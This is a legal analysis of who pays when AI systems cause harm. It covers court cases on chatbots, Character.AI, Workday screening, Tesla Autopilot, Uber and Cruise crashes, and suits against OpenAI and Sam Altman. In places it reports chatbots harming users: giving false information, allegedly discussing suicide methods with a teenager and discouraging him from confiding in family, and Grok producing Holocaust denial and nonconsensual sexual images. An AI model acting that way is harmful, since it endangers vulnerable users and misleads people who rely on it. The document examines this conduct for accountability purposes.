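Someone harmed by an AI system can often sue at least two companies, the developer that built it and the deployer that used it in its own business, but cannot sue the software itself. Petrin sorts the early cases by whether the software gave people information, exposed them to a danger, or made a decision that a company had handed over to it. He found that courts handled all three kinds under existing law and attributed the software's output to the company behind it. Claimants don't always win. Of the five best-known rulings, only the one against Tesla followed a jury trial, and two of the others decided only that a claim could go ahead.

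### When a chatbot gets the facts wrong

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction afterwards, but it linked to a page on the same website that contradicted this. Air Canada refused him a refund, although it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today.

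Moffatt brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation against the airline in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was wrong, that it made the statement carelessly, that he relied on the statement, and that he lost money as a result. In February 2024 the tribunal found for him on every point. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, by the lawyer Kirsten Thompson (2024), gives the damages as C$650.88.

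Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The decision does not bind other courts, and there is no known appeal.

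OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, won a case about a much more damaging falsehood. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him without a trial on 19 May 2025 (ABA Journal), and no appeal is known.

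She gave three reasons, which Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* describes. First, a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damage.

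Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would sometimes invent facts. Cason answered that this would make a developer liable for every mistake, however hard it had tried to prevent them, which is strict liability rather than negligence. She relied on unchallenged expert evidence that OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors were among the best in the industry. Goldman, a law professor, sees a problem with judging OpenAI by an industry standard, because a company that dominates an industry largely sets the standard.

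The facts of the two cases explain the different results better than a rule that deployers pay for their chatbots' mistakes and developers do not. Moffatt believed the chatbot and lost money, whereas Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and Walters lost nothing. If a bank had believed ChatGPT and refused Walters a loan, OpenAI would have lost two of its three defences, though Walters would still have had to prove fault.

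The warnings may also protect developers less as people come to trust AI more. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks it will become harder to argue that a reasonable user doesn't take a chatbot's statements as fact. She expects Walters would have struggled in England too, where claimants must show serious harm to their reputation. English courts would also have to decide who, if anyone, counts as the publisher when a chatbot makes a statement to one person.

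### A chatbot and a teenager's death

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers chatbots that play fictional characters, and he became deeply attached to one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, says that he grew withdrawn and that his mental health declined. He took his own life in February 2024. Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

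In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At this early stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's version of the facts is true, so the ruling shows only that such a claim is legally possible. The judge accepted that releasing the app could create a foreseeable risk of harm, and therefore a duty to take precautions. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech, but the judge was not prepared to decide that at that point.

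Google neither made nor distributed the app, but Garcia argued that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have run without computing services Google tailored to it. The judge held that this, if proved, was enough to make Google liable as a component manufacturer. Google could also be liable for aiding the wrong, because its staff had researched the dangers of an earlier model on which the app was allegedly based. A supplier of computing power is not normally liable for what its customers build, so this part of the ruling depends heavily on how closely the two companies worked together.

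The claims against the founders depended on whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over them. Garcia conceded that it did not under the ordinary rules, but argued that the founders had controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, and had set it up to get around Google's safety rules. The judge gave her 90 days to gather evidence for this and allowed the founders to raise their objection again afterwards. Shazeer had done so by September 2025, according to a footnote in Garcia's Senate testimony (Garcia (2025)).

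No ruling on that objection is known. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character Technologies, Google and both founders, and that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not available, so it isn't known whether either founder paid anything. Both were working for Google again by then (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The objection could come up again, because the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies*, also names both men.

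### Software that screens job applicants

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software sold by Workday, and that all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

American discrimination law mainly binds employers but also covers their agents. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that Workday could count as an agent because its customers had allegedly given it their traditional job of deciding which applicants to reject. This theory treats Workday, a legal person, as the agent, so it is consistent with the rule that software is only a tool. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but let the plaintiff, Mobley, argue that the software had a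 disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantaged a protected group. For that claim, he does not have to show that anyone intended to discriminate.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and no court is known to have decided whether it does.

Petrin observes that Lin was concerned with the results of using software to make hiring decisions and did not object to the practice itself. He also warns that her reasoning depends on the wording of discrimination statutes and may not apply to other areas of law. In discrimination cases, it lets applicants sue the software vendor as well as the employer, because an employer keeps its own duties when it buys software from another company.

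### Working out what Tesla owes

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

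In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly liable for a defective design and inadequate warnings. The award has three parts:

1. The jury valued the harm at $129 million. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), $59 million of this was for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo.
2. It put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation is 33 percent of $129 million, which is $42.57 million.
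3. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the claimants. That brings Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

McGee's share is $86.43 million. Tesla doesn't have to cover it, because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. McGee settled with the claimants before the trial, so they keep whatever he agreed to pay.

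The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and no decision is known.

| Result of the appeal | Compensation | Punitive damages | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
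| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | $0 | $42.57 million |
| Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Fortune (2025). Leaving legal fees aside, the refusal will have saved Tesla money only if the appeal removes the whole verdict or nearly all of the punitive damages.

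A Florida statute normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Bloom applied that limit to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that the limit should be three times Tesla's share of the compensation. Otherwise, a company that was 1 percent at fault for $1 million of harm would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. The brief also cites a 2023 case in which the Florida Supreme Court compared punitive damages with the defendant's reduced share, so this is one of Tesla's better arguments.

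Tesla also has a fair chance of getting the punitive damages overturned altogether. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, points out that the case went to trial only on strict liability, which does not require fault, but Florida allows punitive damages only for misconduct close to manslaughter. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla in another Autopilot case, partly because the system met industry standards and Tesla had warned drivers not to misuse it.

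The arguments over whether Tesla should be liable at all are more evenly balanced. The claimants said the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, checked with a camera that they were paying attention, and braked for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not customary in 2019, and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's own controls. The Chamber adds that Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving out driver assistance entirely, so holding it liable would discourage companies from making cars safer.

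That last argument is incomplete because a driver who believes that the car is monitoring the road may watch it less. A partly automated car can therefore create a danger that an ordinary car does not. The claimants argued that the name "Autopilot" encouraged this belief. How much it influenced McGee, the driver, was a question of fact for the jury, which found him mostly but not entirely to blame.

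The verdict only partly fits Elish's account of the moral crumple zone. The jury assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver, but the manufacturer also faces very large damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that juries may no longer accept Tesla's usual strategy of blaming the driver. Florida's politicians have been more sympathetic to manufacturers. A bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026, but Electrek reports that the state's attorney general has since made similar arguments to the Eleventh Circuit.

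The claimants did not sue Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Plaintiffs still usually sue only the company, as did the nonprofits that went to court in November 2026 to stop the development of the most advanced AI models. Florida, however, has sued OpenAI's Sam Altman by name.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute that bars this argument, AB 316, has been in force since 1 January 2026.

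Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or whatever else the claim requires. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault, as Tesla said of McGee.

Suppose an AI model overheats a heater and burns down a house in California. The manufacturer cannot argue in its defence that the model chose the temperature by itself. In a negligence case, it can still argue that no reasonable test would have revealed that the model could do this, and it could use much of the same evidence. The statute therefore affects how companies can present their defence more than what they can prove. Judging by Moffatt's case, a court might well have rejected the autonomy defence anyway, but claimants in California no longer have to argue against it.

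### Europe's new product liability law

The EU made a larger change in 2024, when it adopted a new Product Liability Directive that expressly covers software and AI systems, whether they run on a device or over the internet. The old directive did not clearly cover software. The new one excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

A manufacturer is strictly liable for defects. After the sale, it remains liable for defects caused by its updates, its failure to provide a necessary safety update, or the system's continued learning under its control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or certain other businesses in the supply chain. A company that substantially modifies a product also takes on a manufacturer's liability.

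The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect is likely, and the company must then prove otherwise. These rules could give the owner of a burned house a reasonable chance with a claim that would otherwise be hopeless because the company holds the test reports and the model.

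The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help someone in Mobley's or Moffatt's position. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of large AI models will probably use this defence often, since even experts cannot fully explain how such models work.

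Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill a year earlier, but governments often miss such deadlines. If one does, an injured person there cannot simply sue a company under the directive, because a directive binds private companies only once national law implements it. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the old law still covers a heater sold in 2025, even if it catches fire in 2028.

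The European Commission's second planned law, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims based on fault. The proposal, published in September 2022, would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October. The EU has therefore made it easier to sue the company that built an AI system than an organisation that used it carelessly. A patient suing a hospital for careless use, for example, still depends on each country's negligence law.

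### Should developers pay even without a defect?

Two US senators, Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, want to settle by statute whether AI is a product. Their AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims under federal law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Its supporters include the trial lawyers' association, several child-safety groups and one AI company, Bria AI. Congress is not known to have passed the bill, which will lapse unless it is enacted before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

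The AI LEAD Act would still require a claimant to show that something was wrong with the product or its warnings. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, would remove that requirement for the worst disasters. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that legislators could adopt. Under this bill, if a very powerful AI model caused a catastrophe, its developer would have to pay even if it had taken every precaution and nobody could point to a defect. American courts already apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives.

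The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over any 12 months. It covers only general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Deployers, universities and ordinary software firms would be exempt. If several developers contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any one of them. A developer that published its model for anyone to download would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified versions.

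The bill's thresholds are so high that it would not have affected any of the five cases. A model that only controls heaters would be exempt as a single-purpose tool, and even if it were not, a series of fires that destroyed 40 houses would fall far below the threshold.

The Institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when all the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that strict liability would give developers a strong reason to make models safe before releasing them. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), opposes strict liability for AI. He thinks courts see the person a system harmed but not the many people it helped. A developer that had to pay for every harm might withdraw a system that did far more good than harm.

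McGinnis's objection is strongest for everyday products. A medical chatbot might save 100 lives and cause one death, but the families of the people it saved pay the developer nothing extra. The objection is weaker against a rule that applies only after a disaster. A developer whose model could plausibly kill 100 people ought to weigh that possibility, even if the model is useful in other ways.

Petrin argues that strict liability for all AI is hard to justify because the risks vary so much between uses, but that it may be appropriate for particular applications. He also doubts that general strict liability for companies is as efficient and fair as its supporters expect.

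Liability also has a practical limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer worth $10 billion would lose everything in either a $10 billion catastrophe or a $100 billion one, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance would help, but the Institute does not list it among the bill's key provisions.

### Contracts that pass the cost on

Even when the law makes a developer liable, a contract can move the cost to somebody else. Suppose the heater company pays a developer $200,000 a year to use its model. Their contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees and requires the heater company to reimburse the developer for any customer claims. A fault in the model then causes fires that do $5 million of damage.

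If the homeowners sue the heater company, it pays them $5 million and can recover at most $200,000, or 4 percent, from the developer. If they sue the developer instead, the contract does not stop them, because they never signed it, but the developer can then recover what it pays from the heater company. Either way, the heater company bears nearly all of the cost, unless it goes bankrupt and the developer has to pay.

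This can be a sensible arrangement. The heater company knows where its heaters will be used and can test the model in cold houses, which the developer may never have thought of. It may also have paid a lower price for taking the risk. However, the Future of Life Institute is concerned that the leading developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or repair a model, though it gives no figures for how often this happens. Its model bill would void any contract that made others reimburse one of these developers.

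Under the new European directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes to someone its product has hurt, but businesses remain largely free to divide the cost among themselves. A manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to reclaim damages from that firm. Such an agreement is binding, but the small firm has to persuade the manufacturer to sign it.

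### When the company cannot pay

A claimant can win on every legal point and still receive very little if the defendant has run out of money. Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, which a court still has to approve. The company says the service will continue.

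An American bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with claims have to join its other creditors. Personal injury claims usually have no collateral behind them, so lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. If $20 million were left for ordinary creditors owed a total of $200 million, each would receive ten cents on the dollar, and a family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000. Insurance might add something, if the policy covered the claim and other claimants had not already used it up.

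The buyer will probably not have to make up the difference. Bankruptcy courts commonly let a buyer take over a business free of its old debts, because otherwise nobody would pay much for it. The same chatbots could therefore keep earning money for a new owner while families they had already harmed competed for a share of the auction price. Families who settled and were paid before the bankruptcy are better off.

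A claim about a chatbot also depends on evidence of what it said. Forty-two attorneys general have objected on privacy grounds to the sale of users' conversations, and the company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18. That protects children's privacy, but a family that has not yet sued would need somebody to preserve the records.

A company's bankruptcy does not usually protect other defendants, so claimants have good reason to look for one that can still pay. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to Character.AI's model and rehired the company's two founders. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". A new claim that Google supplied a defective component may now be worth far more than one against Character.AI, and claims against the founders personally have also become more attractive.

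## Has any executive been held personally to account for an AI failure?

No court is known to have convicted a chief executive, or ordered one to pay damages, because an AI system hurt somebody. One chief executive resigned after a driverless car dragged a pedestrian, and a few others face lawsuits or investigations. At least one has gone to prison in a case involving AI, but that was for deceiving investors.

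News reports often fail to distinguish these outcomes, but only a judgment or a guilty plea establishes what a person did. A lawsuit or an indictment contains only allegations, and a settlement usually includes no admission of wrongdoing. A resignation shows that somebody wanted the executive to leave, which may have little to do with fault.

### The Uber safety driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary. Police found that a television programme had been streaming on her phone and that she had looked away from the road for nearly a third of the journey. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the programme.

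The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

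The Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

The local county attorney's office had once worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai prosecutor, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. She gave no reasons, and the Board did not publish its findings until that November.

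Arizona law may explain why Polk, the prosecutor, did not charge Uber. There, as in many other states, a company is generally guilty of a serious crime only if its directors or a senior manager took part in it, authorised it or recklessly tolerated it. Vasquez, the safety driver, was far too junior to count, so Polk would have needed evidence that somebody senior knew how dangerous the tests were and let them continue.

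The case against the driver was much simpler. When the county attorney, Allister Adel, announced a charge of negligent homicide in September 2020, she said that anyone who gets behind the wheel is responsible for operating the car safely. On that view, the driver was responsible even though a computer was steering. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and prosecutors charged none of its managers.

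Vasquez is close to a textbook case of Elish's moral crumple zone. Newspapers, like the prosecutors, ended up blaming her. According to MIT Technology Review, they blamed Uber at first but turned to the distracted driver within days. The comparison is limited because Vasquez could have stopped the car, and watching the road was her job. It is fair to blame her for looking away and still think it odd that she was the only person charged.

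Kevin Aziz Riad's case in California ended similarly. In December 2019 his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, left a motorway, ran a red light and killed two people in another car. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. Riad owned the car and was not testing it for anyone, so he had more choice than Vasquez about whether to rely on the technology.

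### Cruise

The next well-known case involved a car with no driver to blame. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and pulled the taxi over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

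Cruise got into more trouble over what it told regulators than over the collision. Its staff met officials the next day and played a video of the accident but didn't point out the dragging, apparently trusting the officials to notice it themselves. Poor internet connections interrupted the video at some of the meetings. The company also left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

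Kyle Vogt, the co-founder and chief executive of Cruise, resigned on 19 November. In December the company dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Vogt had founded a robotics company by the following spring.

The penalties fell on the company:

- California's public utilities regulator fined it $112,500.
- The federal road-safety regulator imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024.
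- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

The total was about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. No individual is known to have been charged.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with officials. It blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. That finding deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation, but it helps explain why prosecutors might have charged only the company. To convict an individual of falsifying the report, they would have had to prove that the person knew it was misleading and meant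 to obstruct the government's investigation.

### Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) contains ten counts, nine of them against both Altman and the company.

| Counts | Claim | Against Altman? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive trade practices | Yes |
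| 4 | An unfair practice: collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent | Yes |
| 5 and 6 | Negligence and gross negligence | Yes |
| 7 and 8 | Strict liability for a defective design and for inadequate warnings | Yes |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | No |
| 10 | Public nuisance | Yes |

Florida alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, advised people planning mass shootings and made teenagers dependent on it, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* notes that the state cites the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in the chatbot, and the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In April, the attorney general, James Uthmeier, had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting, but no charges are known to have followed.

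Florida's case against Altman personally rests on his own alleged actions, not his title. The state alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features went into production. Its most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The company allegedly moved the launch to the day before a rival Google release, which left one week for safety tests that should have taken months. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman "personally overruled them", according to the complaint.

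If Florida can prove this, it may meet the usual American test for an officer's personal liability, which is whether the officer took part in the wrong or directed it. But the evidence Florida has given so far is weak. To support the claim that Altman overruled the safety staff, it quotes an employee who said OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. The quotation describes a rushed launch and doesn't mention Altman.

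Much of the rest comes from a long New Yorker article about him. According to the article, Altman told a colleague in 2023 that legal advice was that a new model did not need a safety review. OpenAI's general counsel, when asked, replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". This would be useful evidence because it allows a statement by Altman to be compared with a written record, but Florida will need the documents and witnesses themselves rather than a magazine's account of them.

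The state may not have to prove that Altman knew he was breaking the law. Under Florida's consumer-protection statute, a court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it found one for each of 10,000 children under 13 who used ChatGPT, the maximum would be $100 million.

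Florida uses OpenAI's own research to show that the defendants knew of the danger. The company acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Using the report this way gives other developers a reason not to publish the faults they find.

### How OpenAI has responded

OpenAI first moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, as Breckenridge (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. The count about children's data refers to a federal privacy law, but Florida said it was suing only under state law. In September the case went back to state court. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), resting on a breach of federal law was not enough to bring state consumer-protection claims under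 the federal court's jurisdiction. That is the latest known ruling, and it does not decide whether OpenAI or Altman did anything wrong.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for an injunction. It would stop OpenAI and Altman from developing models without safeguards run by a third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. No decision on it is known.

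OpenAI will probably defend itself as it has in a private lawsuit over the university shooting, where it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Altman can also make a jurisdictional argument that isn't available to the company. He lives in California, and Florida courts usually decline jurisdiction over an officer from another state who acted there only on the company's behalf, unless the claim involves fraud or other intentional misconduct. The founders of Character.AI raised a similar objection. Florida has tried to counter this argument by alleging that Altman took part in deceptive conduct aimed at Floridians, but its negligence claims against him look vulnerable.

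The fraud count would have fit that exception most easily, but it is the only count that leaves Altman out. It relies on OpenAI's advertising, such as a claim that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default. The complaint also quotes Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket, but a judge could easily dismiss that as sales talk.

Texas filed a similar suit on 23 October. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, calls the attempt to hold Altman personally liable unusual. Texas wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve new models. OpenAI replied that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and that AI policy should apply to the whole industry, not one company.

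The second suit adds less than it seems to, because some of its sentences are almost word for word the same as Florida's. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate when he sued, with support from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). This suggests that naming a famous chief executive can be politically useful whatever a court decides, but it doesn't make the allegations false.

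### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son took his own life. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They also allege that Altman knowingly hurried GPT-4o to market and bypassed safety checks. Florida adopted essentially the same theory the following year.

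OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents reply that a product shouldn't keep discussing suicide with a child after it has detected the danger.

Seven more suits, four of them over suicides, followed in California that month and also named Altman. By June 2026 OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). There is no known verdict in Raine's case, and no known ruling holds Altman personally liable in any of these suits.

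The Raines' suit may be a better test of Altman's liability than Florida's suit. Altman lives in California, so he cannot object to a California court's jurisdiction over him, and the judge would have to consider what he did. The Raines still have to prove that extra weeks of testing would have revealed the problem, that OpenAI would then have fixed it, and that the fix would have saved Adam. If they succeed against the company, they may not need to pursue the claim against Altman.

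### The French investigation of Musk and Grok

French prosecutors have pursued executives under criminal law. The Paris prosecutor's office began investigating X, Elon Musk's social network, in 2025 over complaints that its algorithms distorted public debate. It later extended the investigation to Grok, X's built-in chatbot, after Grok produced posts denying the Holocaust and users had it make nonconsensual sexual images of real people. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing sexual images of children.

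In February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices. They summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, to voluntary interviews in April as the people who had run the company in fact or in law. Musk did not attend. X called the investigation political and denied wrongdoing.

The summons was not a charge, and no trial or conviction is known. To convict Musk, prosecutors would have to show more than that he was in charge, because French law generally punishes people only for their own acts, and an accomplice must have helped knowingly. If Musk stays out of France, a court might have to try him in his absence. His case shows that prosecutors are willing to treat executives as suspects over what a model produced, but it has not yet shown that they can convict one.

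American investigators have also named executives in their announcements. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed documents from OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, another AI company, and announced it as an investigation into OpenAI and Altman (Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). A subpoena is a demand for information, not an accusation of a crime.

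### Executives who lied about their AI

Prosecutors have had more success against executives who deceived investors. Paul Roberts was chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company that claimed its AI tool could detect fraudulent ad clicks. In 2020, as Kubient prepared to list its shares, it reported about $1.3 million of revenue for testing the tool on another company's data. Kubient had not done the tests, and Roberts had employees invent reports to convince the auditors. He pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2024, and in March 2025 a federal judge in New York sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

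Federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025, alleging that he passed off human work as AI. Nate sold a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to fill in the checkout forms of any online shop. Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors before the company ran out of money in 2023. Prosecutors say the true automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. They also allege that he hid the real rate from most employees by restricting access to it and calling it a trade secret. These remain allegations, and no plea or verdict is known.

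Suppose the heater company's chief executive tells investors that an AI model makes 95 percent of temperature adjustments. The company's dashboard shows that the figure is 3 percent, because staff make the rest by hand. A prosecutor needs the recording of the presentation, the dashboard, and an email showing that the chief executive had read it. Such a case reaches the chief executive because the false statement is itself the wrong, and the person who made it is on the recording. The prosecutor does not have to prove that any particular investor relied on the statement, as an investor suing for damages normally would.

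If the model actually controls the heaters and one of them burns down a house, the chief executive did not set the temperature. The prosecutor has to find out why the model chose it, which of many decisions allowed that, and what the chief executive knew about the risk at the time. Knowing that "the model sometimes overheats" is also much vaguer than knowing that "the figure is 3 percent". The chatbot cases are harder still because a person acted between the model's words and the death.

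Chief executives of young companies also usually talk to investors themselves, and investors keep the emails and can afford lawyers. Securities fraud is an old crime that prosecutors know well, whereas American federal law has no general offence of releasing a dangerous AI model. But a false statement can't always be traced to one person. Cruise admitted making one, but so many people had known about the dragging and dealt with the regulators that it was hard to tell who had lied.

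### Who lost what

The table is current as of early December 2026 and includes two cases from the previous section, the Tesla crash in Key Largo and the settlement over Character.AI's chatbots.

| Case | Operator or driver | Executives | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Guilty plea, three years' probation | No charges | No charges, private settlement |
| Tesla, California, 2019 | No-contest plea, two years' probation | No charges | No charges |
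| Tesla, Key Largo, 2019 | Private settlement | Not sued | $242.57 million verdict, under appeal |
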